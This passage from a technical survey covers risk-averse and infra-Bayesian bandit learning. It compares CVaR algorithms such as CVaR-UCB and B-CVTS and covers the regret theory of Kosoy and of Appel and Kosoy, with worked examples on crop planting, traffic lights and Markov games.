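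CVaR_α = max over b of (1/α) · ∫₀ᵇ (α − F(y)) dy.

If an estimate of F is off by at most d everywhere, the CVaR is therefore off by at most d/α. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed frequencies from n samples are within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of F at every x. An error of at most ε in the CVaR thus requires no more than

n = ln(2/δ) / (2α²ε²)

samples. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, this is 738 samples at α = 0.5 and 73,778 at α = 0.05. For the mean it is 185.

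These numbers are enough for any distribution between 0 and 1, but many distributions need far fewer samples. Suppose an arm pays 0 with probability α/2 and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.5 for every α. The estimate is then 1 minus the observed frequency of zeros divided by α. For two standard errors to equal 0.1, the learner needs 300 samples at α = 0.5 and 3,900 at α = 0.05. The number grows by a factor of 13 instead of 100 because the observed frequency of a rare event varies little, which partly offsets the effect of dividing by α.

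### Pessimism about unfamiliar arms

*Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety* (Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud, 2013) proposed MARAB, an early CVaR algorithm for areas such as energy management and robotics, where trying an unknown action can do damage. MARAB estimates each arm's CVaR from its lowest rewards and subtracts a term that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls, so if two arms have the same estimate, it picks the one it has pulled more often.

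MARAB still explores a little. During an arm's first 1/α pulls, the estimate is the arm's lowest reward so far, which can only fall, so the algorithm switches to arms it has pulled less. But an arm with poor early rewards may never be pulled again. Galichet and colleagues prove a regret bound only for MIN, which is MARAB without the subtracted term in the limit as α goes to 0. MIN pulls the arm whose lowest reward so far is highest. Its regret, measured in means, is logarithmic if the arm with the highest minimum also has the highest mean and every arm has enough probability near its minimum.

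The last condition matters because MIN learns slowly when bad outcomes are rare, yet these outcomes are the main reason to choose a small α. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 30 pulls are enough to see one below 0.1 with 95% probability. If the bad outcome has probability 0.001, it takes about 3,000 pulls to see it at least once with 95% probability.

Whether pessimism is a flaw depends partly on what regret should measure. Each exploratory pull of a dangerous arm adds only the difference between that arm's CVaR and the best arm's to the CVaR regret. A learner can therefore have low regret even if it deliberately pulls dangerous arms until it is sure they are worse.

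### Optimism with a confidence band

CVaR-UCB, the algorithm of Tamkin and co-authors, is risk-averse in its evaluation of outcomes but optimistic about what it does not know. In each round, it does the following for every arm:

1. It computes ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of pulls and δ = 1/T².
2. It replaces the lowest ε fraction of the arm's observed rewards with the maximum possible reward, U.
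3. It computes the CVaR of the altered sample.

Then it pulls the arm with the highest result. With T = 10,000 and 100 pulls, ε is 0.31, so the algorithm replaces the lowest 31 rewards. For α = 0.2, the result is the average of roughly the 32nd to 51st lowest original rewards. After 2,500 pulls, it replaces only about 6% of the rewards. The U-UCB algorithm of Cassel and colleagues instead adds a bonus to the estimated CVaR, which is equivalent to raising every observed reward by the same amount, possibly beyond U.

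With high probability, the altered CVaR is at least the true one for every arm. A worse arm can therefore get more pulls only while its CVaR is overestimated by at least Δ, its gap to the best arm. After n pulls the overestimate is at most (U/α)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), which falls to Δ after about 4U²·ln(√2·T)/(α²Δ²) pulls. The regret is at most 4U²·ln(√2·T)/(α²Δ) + 3Δ per worse arm, and at most (4U/α)·√(KT·ln(√2·T)) + 3KU in total for K arms, whatever their gaps. With α = 1, these are essentially the bounds for ordinary UCB.

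The factor 1/α in the worst-case bound is larger than necessary. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) shows that the best possible rate is √(KT/α), up to logarithmic factors. For α = 0.05, this reduces the factor from 20 to about 4.5.

The lower bound uses arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose one arm gives 1 with probability 1 − α and another gives 1 with probability 1 − α + ε. Their CVaRs are 0 and g = ε/α. Because zeros are rare, the learner can tell the arms apart after about α/ε² = 1/(αg²) pulls. Each mistaken pull adds g to the regret, so exploring adds about 1/(αg), while failing to explore adds about gT. These are equal when g = 1/√(αT), which makes the regret about √(T/α).

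Wang and colleagues attain this rate with Bernstein-UCB, which estimates E[max(b − X, 0)], the expectation in the formula that expresses CVaR as a maximum over b. At the best b, the α-quantile, max(b − X, 0) is nonzero with probability at most α, so its variance is at most α. A confidence bonus based on this variance is much smaller than one based only on the range of the rewards. Tamkin and co-authors had proposed a similar algorithm, Brown-UCB, but its bonus is reliable only for continuous reward distributions. Bernstein-UCB removes that restriction by adding a term that shrinks like 1/n.

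### Thompson sampling and the instance-dependent lower bound

For arms that stay fixed as T grows, Baudry and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of times the learner must pull each worse arm. For large T, this is at least

E[N_a(T)] ≈ ln T / K_a, where K_a = inf { KL(P_a‖G) : CVaR_α(G) ≥ c* }.

G ranges over the distributions that the learner considers possible for arm a. The bound applies to every learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every bandit in the class. Such a learner can neglect arm a only after ruling out every G that would make it at least as good as the best arm. Each pull provides, on average, KL(P_a‖G) units of evidence against G, and the learner needs about ln T units. The G with the smallest KL(P_a‖G) among those it must rule out therefore determines the number of pulls.

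Suppose α = 0.2 and two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.95, and 0 otherwise. Their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.75. If the learner knows that rewards are 0 or 1, the closest G is the distribution of the better arm, and K_a = 0.1·ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.95) ≈ 0.0207. Over 10,000 rounds, this gives about 446 pulls of the worse arm and a regret of about 111. The bound for CVaR-UCB allows about 15,300 pulls of that arm, more than the number of rounds.

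The Thompson sampling algorithms of Baudry and colleagues match the lower bound to leading order. One of them, B-CVTS, is for continuous rewards with a known upper limit. For each arm, it keeps a list of the rewards received, plus one invented reward equal to the limit. In each round, it divides a total probability of 1 at random among the items on each arm's list, with all divisions equally likely. It then computes the CVaR of each resulting distribution and pulls the arm with the highest CVaR.

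The random division takes the place of a confidence bonus. If α = 0.2, the limit is 1 and all of an arm's rewards so far were 0, its value exceeds 0.5 only if the invented reward gets more than 0.9 of the probability. The chance of this is 0.1 after one pull, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three, so an arm with unlucky early rewards always has some chance of another pull. When the rewards come from a known finite list, M-CVTS does the same with one invented observation of each possible reward, and is then ordinary Thompson sampling with a uniform prior.

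Chang's 2026 preprint, *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, extends the result to every continuous risk functional, including entropic risk and the Sharpe ratio. It also covers unbounded rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, for which the algorithm needs no invented reward. The proof assumes a unique best arm and reward distributions with bounded density, so it does not cover rewards that are always 0 or 1. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) applies Thompson sampling for CVaR to tree search, a planning method that treats each decision point as a small bandit. The return distributions change as the search continues, and the algorithm adds a bonus proportional to t^(1/4)/√n to each sampled CVaR.

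### How the algorithms perform

Baudry and colleagues ran three algorithms on the planting problem for 10,000 simulated seasons and averaged the results over 1,040 repetitions. The table shows the total regret in tonnes per hectare. The column for random choice follows from the CVaRs of the four dates.

| α | Random choice | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | B-CVTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,203 | 3,128 | 760 | 192 |
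| 0.2 | 6,028 | 4,867 | 1,024 | 202 |
| 0.8 | 3,695 | 1,411 | 888 | 287 |

At α = 0.05, U-UCB does barely better than picking dates at random, even after 10,000 seasons. Baudry and colleagues blame loose confidence bounds for the weak results of both UCB algorithms.

Another experiment used 400 random problems with 30 arms and α = 0.05. Between 10,000 and 40,000 rounds, average regret rose from 2,016 to 6,894 for CVaR-UCB and from 211 to 264 for B-CVTS. The logarithmic guarantee of CVaR-UCB is not yet visible at this scale. B-CVTS needs an upper bound on the rewards, but a cautious overestimate made little difference in further tests.

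Ten thousand seasons is far too many for actual farming unless the learner pools data from many farms. Baudry and colleagues leave open how best to make recommendations to a group of farmers at once when the results arrive months later.

### Rewards without a known limit

If an arm's losses can be arbitrarily large, no number of samples is enough to estimate its CVaR without further assumptions. Suppose an arm pays 1 except for a one-in-a-million chance of paying −1,000,000. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is about −19, but a learner that pulls it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing only ones. The α-quantile is easier to estimate because it depends on how many rewards are below it, not how far below they are. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) points out that estimating the quantile well requires no assumption about the tail.

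For CVaR, the learner usually has to know a parameter that limits how heavy the tails are. Tatlı and colleagues match earlier CVaR regret bounds for tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Their algorithm explores first and then commits, but it also needs the gap between the arms as input. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) also covers heavier tails and applies its bounds to finding the best arm within a fixed number of pulls. Its algorithm drops the arm with the worst estimated CVaR after each phase. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* studies algorithms that work without information about how heavy the tails are. These methods look for a good final choice, so they do not bound the regret along the way.

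### Risk as a constraint

A decision-maker may instead want the highest mean among the arms whose CVaR meets some minimum. For the planting dates at α = 0.2, days 87 and 102 meet a minimum of 1,000 kg, and day 87 is better because its mean is higher. Only day 102 meets a minimum of 1,200 kg, and no date meets a minimum of 2,000 kg.

*Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) uses three separate regrets, following Kagrecha and co-authors. For pulling an acceptable arm with a lower mean, the regret is the difference in means. For pulling an unacceptable arm, it is the amount by which the arm misses the minimum. If no arm is acceptable, it is the gap in CVaR between the pulled arm and the best arm. The algorithm draws a plausible mean and variance for every arm, keeps the arms that would be acceptable if the draws were correct, and pulls the one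 with the best drawn mean. If it keeps none, it pulls the arm with the best drawn CVaR.

The regret bounds of Chang and colleagues rely on a formula for the CVaR of a normal distribution that seems to be wrong. The formula multiplies the mean by a factor that depends on the risk level, but adding a constant to a reward should raise its CVaR by exactly that constant. With the correct formula, the standard deviation increasingly dominates as the tail fraction shrinks, whereas Chang and colleagues conclude that the problem becomes risk-neutral.

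### When the whole sequence counts

A clinical trial can have a continuum of arms, such as all doses of a drug. Rivera Cardoso and Xu (2018), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit*, study this case for losses that are convex in the dose. They bound both the sum of the CVaR gaps and the regret on the CVaR of the patients' realized losses. For one-dimensional doses, these bounds grow like √T and T^(3/4) respectively, up to logarithmic factors.

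The second bound requires strong convexity, meaning the loss curves upward by at least a certain amount. A dose with nearly the best CVaR must then be close to the best dose, so each patient's loss is similar under the two doses. But a CVaR gap of ε only guarantees that the doses are within about √ε of each other. A gap of 1/√T per round therefore allows a loss difference of about T^(−1/4), which adds up to T^(3/4) over T rounds.

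*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) instead aims to keep the CVaR of the realized losses below a target in the long run. Because this CVaR is not a sum over rounds, the method uses the formula with b to turn the problem into one about average loss. The paper then gives upper and lower bounds on the regret of the resulting game.

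### The CVaR bandit in dual form

Let C(P_a) be the credal set that the dual formula for CVaR assigns to arm a. The regret of the CVaR bandit is then

R_T = E[ sum over t of ( max over a of min over Q in C(P_a) of E_Q[X] − min over Q in C(P_{a_t}) of E_Q[X] ) ].

The CVaR bandit values each arm by its expected reward under the worst distribution Q that CVaR allows, but the rewards are always drawn from P_a. Suppose α = 0.2 and an arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Under the worst Q, half the rewards are zeros, but in 1,000 pulls the learner sees about 100 zeros, rather than the 500 expected under Q.

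The learner therefore has to work out the worst Q from samples of P, which it does by giving the lowest fifth of its sample five times the usual weight and ignoring the rest. Small values of α need more samples for the same accuracy because only αn of the n samples count. If the rewards came from the worst Q itself, a plain average would be enough, and 185 samples would give an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence for every α.

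CVaR-UCB thus combines two sets of distributions in opposite ways. One is the confidence band, which contains the distributions G that are consistent with the arm's rewards so far. The other is the credal set C(G). The algorithm scores an arm by

max over G in the band of min over Q in C(G) of E_Q[X].

It is optimistic about which G is the true distribution and pessimistic about what nature would do with it, while MARAB is in effect pessimistic about both. The band shrinks with every pull but the credal set does not, so after a million pulls the learner knows P almost exactly and still values the arm at 0.5, although the arm's rewards have averaged about 0.9.

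## A bandit whose arms are sets of distributions

In the CVaR bandit, each arm's rewards all come from one fixed distribution. In the bandit that Kosoy introduced in the 2024 thesis and developed in a 2025 journal article, nature can actually draw from any distribution in the arm's credal set. This bandit has the same rules as Kosoy and Pathak's. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each arm x, and an outcome y gives the reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

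The value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over h(x), and v* is the highest value of any arm. Infra-Bayesian regret after T rounds is T·v* minus the total reward the learner guarantees.

### Traffic lights

Kosoy illustrates the setting with a small city. Two roads lead out of a residential neighborhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each crossing has a traffic light, and every day the learner sets how long each direction gets green and red. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the total time drivers spend at red lights. If a light is red for r seconds and green for g seconds, a driver meets red with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is r²/(2(r + g)).

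The learner assumes that the expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips are both constant, but it doesn't know either constant. The split between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films, or the light settings, which the residents know before they leave home. The hypothesis leaves this split to nature.

Suppose the constants are 0.9 for the neighborhood and 0.1 for the crossing road, in units of some large number of drivers. The learner can keep every light at 20 seconds, or lengthen either the green light toward the beach or the one toward the cinema to 40 seconds. The table shows the total waiting time.

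| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds everywhere | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Longer green toward the beach | 4.83 | 6.33 |
| Longer green toward the cinema | 6.33 | 4.83 |

If these are the only arms, the comparator keeps 20 seconds everywhere. If the residents alternate between beach and cinema, a learner that adjusts the lights to yesterday's traffic has a waiting time of 6.33 every day, so its regret is 0.83 per day. If the residents always go to the beach, a learner that keeps 20 seconds everywhere has no regret, although a longer green light toward the beach would reduce the waiting time by 0.67 per day.

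The learner can still estimate both constants because it sees the traffic counts. Over many days, the average number of trips on the crossing road approaches its constant, and the average total of beach and cinema trips approaches the other, however nature splits that total. From the waiting time alone, the learner could not tell a change in the split from a change in the total.

### Finitely many arms

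If there are finitely many arms, every class of crisp bandit hypotheses is learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory post on results that are mostly Kosoy's, gives a short proof. In it, the learner pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far and tries the other arms at a rate that falls toward zero but never reaches it.

Let x* be the arm with the value v* under the true hypothesis. Each time the learner pulls x*, nature must choose a distribution with mean at least v*, so the average reward of x* eventually cannot be much below v*. Outside its exploratory rounds, the learner only pulls an arm whose average is at least as high as that of x*. Nature can give another arm high rewards for a while, but the learner switches when that arm's average falls below v*. The total reward is therefore at least T·v* minus an amount that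 becomes negligible relative to T. The learner never uses the class of hypotheses, so the same learner achieves this for every class.

Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits achieve regret of order √(KT) for K arms. They compete with the best arm in hindsight, which earns at least as much as x*, and x* earns at least v* per round on average.

These guarantees only limit worst-case losses, so some strange policies also meet them. In a variant of an example from the post, the learner loses 3 when it rains and 1 when it takes a useless action. The weather does not depend on what the learner does, and each hypothesis only limits the daily probability of rain to some interval. One policy takes the useless action as long as sun and rain strictly alternate, and never again after the pattern breaks. If the highest allowed probability of rain is below 1, the pattern soon breaks. If constant rain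 is allowed, it is the worst case, because the learner loses 3 per day, compared with an average of 2.5 under the alternating pattern. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis in the class, but if the weather does alternate, it loses an unnecessary 1 per day forever. Adding a hypothesis to the class under which every second day is sunny would exclude the policy.

### Linear hypotheses

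The traffic problem has infinitely many arms, since durations can vary continuously, and a bound that grows with K is useless there. Adversarial algorithms for infinitely many arms need the reward to vary regularly from arm to arm, but drivers may suddenly change their habits when a light passes some threshold. Kosoy instead puts the regularity into the credal sets:

- The credal set of an arm consists of all distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations.
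- Each hypothesis corresponds to a vector θ, and the equations have the form F(x, θ, y) = 0, where F is linear in θ and in y.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does.

In the traffic example, one equation fixes the average number of trips on the crossing road, and the other fixes the average total of beach and cinema trips. Nature can choose any distribution that satisfies both equations.

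The algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise UCB"), keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, which at first contains all of them. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It finds the plausible hypothesis θ under which some arm has the highest value.
2. It pulls that arm until the average outcome ȳ is precise enough to shrink the plausible set substantially.
3. It discards the hypotheses whose equations ȳ clearly violates.

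Suppose ȳ satisfies the equations of θ. Then

average reward ≥ r(x, ȳ) ≥ value of x under θ ≥ v*.

The first step follows from convexity. The second holds because the value of x is the lowest reward among all average outcomes that satisfy the equations, and ȳ is one of them. The third holds because θ is the most optimistic plausible hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is also plausible with high probability. So when ȳ satisfies the equations, the learner has no regret on these pulls, even if θ is false. If ȳ violates the equations, the learner may have regret, but it can discard θ. The learner may therefore never discard a false hypothesis if the average outcomes keep satisfying its equations.

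As in CVaR-UCB, the learner is optimistic about the hypothesis and pessimistic about nature. Kosoy shows that the regret is at most

Õ(R·S⁻¹·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√T),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, D_Z is the dimension of θ and D_W is the number of equations. R is large, roughly, when some changes in θ barely affect the equations. S is small when the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the outcome space at a shallow angle. A point that satisfies the equations and is almost a possible outcome can then be far from every possible outcome that satisfies them. The thesis shows that both parameters are necessary, because examples rule out any power-law bound that omits either of them. For ordinary linear bandits, whose mean reward is a linear function of D features of the arm, the bound grows like D²√T, whereas the best possible rate is D√T.

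The √T bound is useful only over very long horizons. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month, one of three symptoms is unpredictable, and five parameters are unknown. Here R is at most 12, S = 1, D_Z = 10 and D_W = 5. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is about 4,600·√T. If rewards vary by at most 1, this is smaller than the trivial bound T only after about 21 million months.

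### Hypotheses that bound the reward from one side

The linear theory covers equations but not inequalities. Kosoy remarks that when the learner sees only its reward, hypotheses that merely give an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds, but does not spell out the argument.

When there are many arms, a learner can take a very long time to find a good one. Suppose every unit vector x in 100 dimensions is an arm, and the hypothesis θ, also a unit vector, requires a mean reward of at least θ·x. The best arm is x = θ, with a value of 1. Suppose also that nature sets the reward to exactly 0.5 for every arm with θ·x ≤ 0.5 and to θ·x for the others. Fewer than one arm in three million gives more than 0.5, and from any other arm the learner learns only that θ is not close to x. After a million rounds, the learner has most likely lost 0.5 in every round. If the hypothesis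 required a mean of exactly θ·x and there were no noise, the learner could find θ with 100 well-chosen pulls.

CVaR leads to inequalities of this kind. For the arm that gives reward 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the credal set at α = 0.2 contains every distribution on {0, 1} with expected reward at least 0.5. The sphere example is hard because it has so many arms. With only a few arms, the simple learner from the previous proof handles inequalities just as well as equations.

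### Balancing reward and information

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) drops the linear assumptions and develops a theory for general classes of crisp hypotheses. It defines regret as above, with rewards between 0 and 1. An arm can also be a policy for a whole episode, with the sequence of states and rewards as its outcome, so the theory includes episodic reinforcement learning.

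Several hypotheses can be true at the same time. If an arm's mean reward is always 0.6, the hypotheses that the mean is at least 0.4 and that it is at least 0.5 are both true. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis in the class must do nearly as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis provides.

The theory needs a way to measure how well a hypothesis fits the learner's current belief. For ordinary distributions, Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, whose square is

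D²(μ, ν) = 1 − sum over outcomes o of √(μ(o)·ν(o)).

For two sets of distributions, they define an asymmetric distance:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero whenever Ψ is a subset of Φ. Suppose the learner believes that an arm pays 1 with probability 0.6, and a hypothesis allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The distance from the belief to the hypothesis is zero because the hypothesis allows 0.6. The distance from the hypothesis to the belief is 0.14 because the hypothesis also allows probabilities below 0.6, which the belief excludes.

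Dylan Foster and co-authors had introduced the decision-estimation coefficient for ordinary hypotheses in 2021. It expresses the idea that each choice should either earn a good reward or provide information. Let M̄ be the learner's current belief, p a probability distribution over arms, and v*(M) the best value of any arm under hypothesis M. In one of the versions for credal sets, the coefficient is

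min over p of max over M of { v*(M) − (expected reward of p under M̄) − γ·(average of D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) for a drawn from p) },

where γ is the value of information in units of reward.

Suppose that under the belief, arm 1 yields 1 with probability 0.5 and arm 2 yields 1 with probability 0.4. The class contains this belief and a hypothesis under which arm 2 yields 1 with probability at least 0.6 and arm 1 is unconstrained. Let γ = 50, and let p be the probability of pulling arm 2. If the belief is right, the learner loses 0.1p. If the other hypothesis is true, the shortfall is 0.1 + 0.1p, minus about 1.01p for the information from arm 2. The larger of these two amounts is smallest when p is about 0.1, so the learner pulls the seemingly worse arm in about a tenth of the rounds.

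The main theorem uses a version called the fuzzy coefficient. For a given accuracy ε, it is the minimum over γ of γε² plus the larger of zero and the coefficient above. The original theory has a version with a sharp cutoff, which ignores hypotheses farther than ε from the belief. The fuzzy version still counts them, but with less weight. For example, a hypothesis at squared distance 2ε² can count half. "Fuzzy" here does not refer to hypotheses in which distributions have degrees of membership.

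### A market for beliefs

The learner still needs a belief for each round, and averaging past outcomes can fail. If nature gives high rewards on an arm for a long time and then low ones, the average stays too high for many rounds. Appel and Kosoy therefore need to guarantee both that the belief stays close to the true hypothesis and that it does not overestimate the rewards nature actually gives. Ordinary learning theory needs only the first guarantee, which is not enough here. If the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and nature always gives 0.8, then a belief of 0.9 fits the hypothesis perfectly but is still too optimistic.

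Their estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they do not fit the hypothesis. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome, and these odds are the learner's belief. If a hypothesis is true and the odds are far from it, its bettor makes money on average. Since no bettor can own more than the total wealth, the odds cannot stay far from a true hypothesis for long. Another bettor makes money whenever the odds are too optimistic about rewards, which prevents persistent overestimation.

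This pessimistic bettor starts with about half of the wealth, and the others share the rest equally. With n hypotheses, the squared distances between the odds and a true hypothesis then add up to at most ln(2n/δ) over all rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is close to the bound for ordinary Bayesian updating. For infinite classes, the estimator uses a finite number of slightly enlarged credal sets that together cover the class.

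The decision rule, E2D ("estimations to decisions"), picks the distribution over arms that minimizes the fuzzy coefficient. It also discards hypotheses that have been too far from the belief in total. If β bounds the sum of squared distances and α_T bounds the total overestimate of rewards, the regret is at most

2T·dec(√(β/T)) + α_T + 2Tδ,

where dec(ε) is the fuzzy coefficient under the worst possible belief. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the first term is of order √(βT). For linear hypotheses this gives Õ(D_Z·(1/S + 1)·R·√(D_W·T)), so the dependence on D_Z is now linear. In the medication example, the bound becomes nontrivial after about 290,000 months instead of 21 million.

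### When a power law is possible

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound in terms of the same coefficient. The table shows how regret grows under the two bounds, ignoring the difficulty of estimation.

| dec(ε) proportional to | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds therefore determine whether regret of order T^q is possible for some q < 1, but not the exact rate. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimator's errors grow more slowly than T, then E2D achieves such regret. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can achieve it.

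Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable only if such a power law holds. Their definition is stricter than the one used so far, which also allows regret of order T/ln T.

### Episodes and the best policy in hindsight

The comparator in these results is less demanding than the best arm in hindsight, which a learner can match when there are only a few arms. With policies in place of arms, matching it can take an exponential number of episodes. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study episodes of H steps in which an unseen opponent influences the rewards and transitions. They prove that for every learner some opponent forces a regret of order at least

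min{ √(2^H·T), T }

against the best policy in hindsight, where T is now the number of episodes.

The construction resembles a combination lock with a secret code of H bits. At each step, the learner must choose the action that matches the next bit and the current state, and it gets the high reward only if every action in the episode is correct. The opponent keeps the code fixed but randomizes the transitions, so the learner cannot tell from the states whether an action was right. It can only try whole codes, as in a bandit with 2^H arms. Regret is measured against a comparator in hindsight that uses the correct code. With 20 steps, there are about a million codes, and the regret grows linearly for roughly a million episodes.

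Appel and Kosoy cite this result as the reason for their own definition of regret. The reward a policy can guarantee is a much easier target in this example. The opponent could also choose a new code in every episode, so no policy can guarantee more than a blind guess would earn.

Tian and colleagues therefore measure regret against the minimax value of the game, which is the highest expected total reward that a policy can guarantee against every opponent. For each state, their algorithm estimates the value and runs an adversarial bandit algorithm. It gives recent episodes more weight because the opponent may change its behavior. It does not learn the transitions, because that would be impossible without seeing the opponent's actions. Its regret does not depend on how many actions the opponent has.

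Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, explain why this kind of algorithm has difficulty achieving √T regret. If its estimates use about W past episodes, it can lose an amount proportional to W before they catch up with a change, and about T/√W because of noise. The two losses are equal when W is T^(2/3), at T^(2/3) each.

| | Regret bound | Opponent sees the learner's action first | Efficient algorithm |
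|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Õ(H²·(S·A·T²)^(1/3)) | no | yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | Õ(H·√(S³·A·T)) | yes | no |
| Liu and colleagues | Õ(H^(3/2)·S·√(A·T)) | no | no |

S is the number of states and A the number of actions, but Liu and colleagues count the states at all steps together. Appel and Kosoy normalize the total reward of an episode to about 1, which accounts for one factor of H relative to Tian and colleagues. After correcting for this, Appel and Kosoy's bound is smaller than Tian and colleagues' once T exceeds S⁷·A, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states and 2 actions, that takes 20 million episodes.

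Appel and Kosoy say their bound improves on that of Tian and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues point out that it does not carry over to the regret Tian and colleagues use, because Appel and Kosoy measure regret against a lower value. Suppose the learner wins 1 if it picks the same side of a coin as the opponent, and 0 otherwise. If the two choose simultaneously, the learner can guarantee an average of 0.5 by choosing at random. If the opponent sees the learner's choice first, it can always win, so the guaranteed value is 0. A learner that loses every episode then has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure, but a regret of 0.5 per episode by that of Tian and colleagues.

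Liu and colleagues' algorithm achieves √T regret against this higher value, but its running time is exponential in the number of states. Appel and Kosoy do not address the computational efficiency of their algorithm. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret is an open question. All three results assume that every episode starts afresh, and actions with lasting consequences raise separate problems.

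### An implementation

Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning at a workshop in 2026. Their agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state. It stores only the extreme points of its infradistribution, updates them after each outcome and picks the policy with the best worst-case score. When its infradistribution has a single element, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent in four simulated bandits, as expected.

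In another test, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round, and learns nothing from the results. Bayesian agents that are certain of one pair of probabilities can pick arm 1 and get an expected reward of only 0.3. The comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2.

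The main experiment does involve learning, since the agent starts each run without knowing which arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of yielding −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1% and that a run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but it treats whether the world is safe as nature's choice. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always pull the arm with the highest expected reward.

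| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Pulling the dangerous arm in a risky world adds 9.6 to regret on average, and pulling the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. Avoiding the dangerous arm is therefore better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky. The Bayesian agent with a 1% prior on the world being risky pulls the dangerous arm until the first catastrophe, which takes a median of 69 pulls. Thompson sampling hardly helps, with a median regret of 595.2. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm in about 99 of 100 rounds. It does much better than a Bayesian agent whose prior is wrong by a factor of 99. Compared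 with a Bayesian agent that has the right prior, it does no better in risky worlds and much worse in safe ones.

Regret in this experiment is relative to a policy that knows whether the world is safe. If regret were instead relative to what a policy can guarantee across both kinds of world, the agent's losses in safe worlds would not count, because that policy would also avoid the higher-reward arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds remain linear in time.

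### Only credal sets

All the sublinear regret guarantees in this section are for crisp hypotheses. The learnability proof for finitely many arms, the bound for IUCB and the theory of Appel and Kosoy all assume that a hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. The Markov games are also crisp, because the opponent can mix its hidden actions freely and without penalty. The agent of Aryal and colleagues can store the weights and constants of a non-crisp infradistribution, but it comes with no sublinear regret bound.

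The theory of Appel and Kosoy therefore allows the credal sets of CVaR, but not entropic risk or the monotone version of mean-variance, both of which have penalties. The learnability proof relies on nature never being able to push the mean reward of the best arm below v*. When there is a penalty, nature can do so by incurring it, and the proof does not cover this case. When the thesis came out, Kosoy described extending its results to non-crisp infradistributions as a natural open question.

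## The same two arms judged by risk aversion and by ambiguity aversion

CVaR and the credal set from its dual formula give every arm the same value, but they can lead to very different behavior. In a bandit with two arms, arm A always pays 0.5, and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of B's outcomes is all zeros, so B's CVaR is 0 and A is the better arm by this measure. A CVaR learner with low regret must settle on A. Each pull of B adds 0.5 to its regret, although B pays 0.4 more than A on average.

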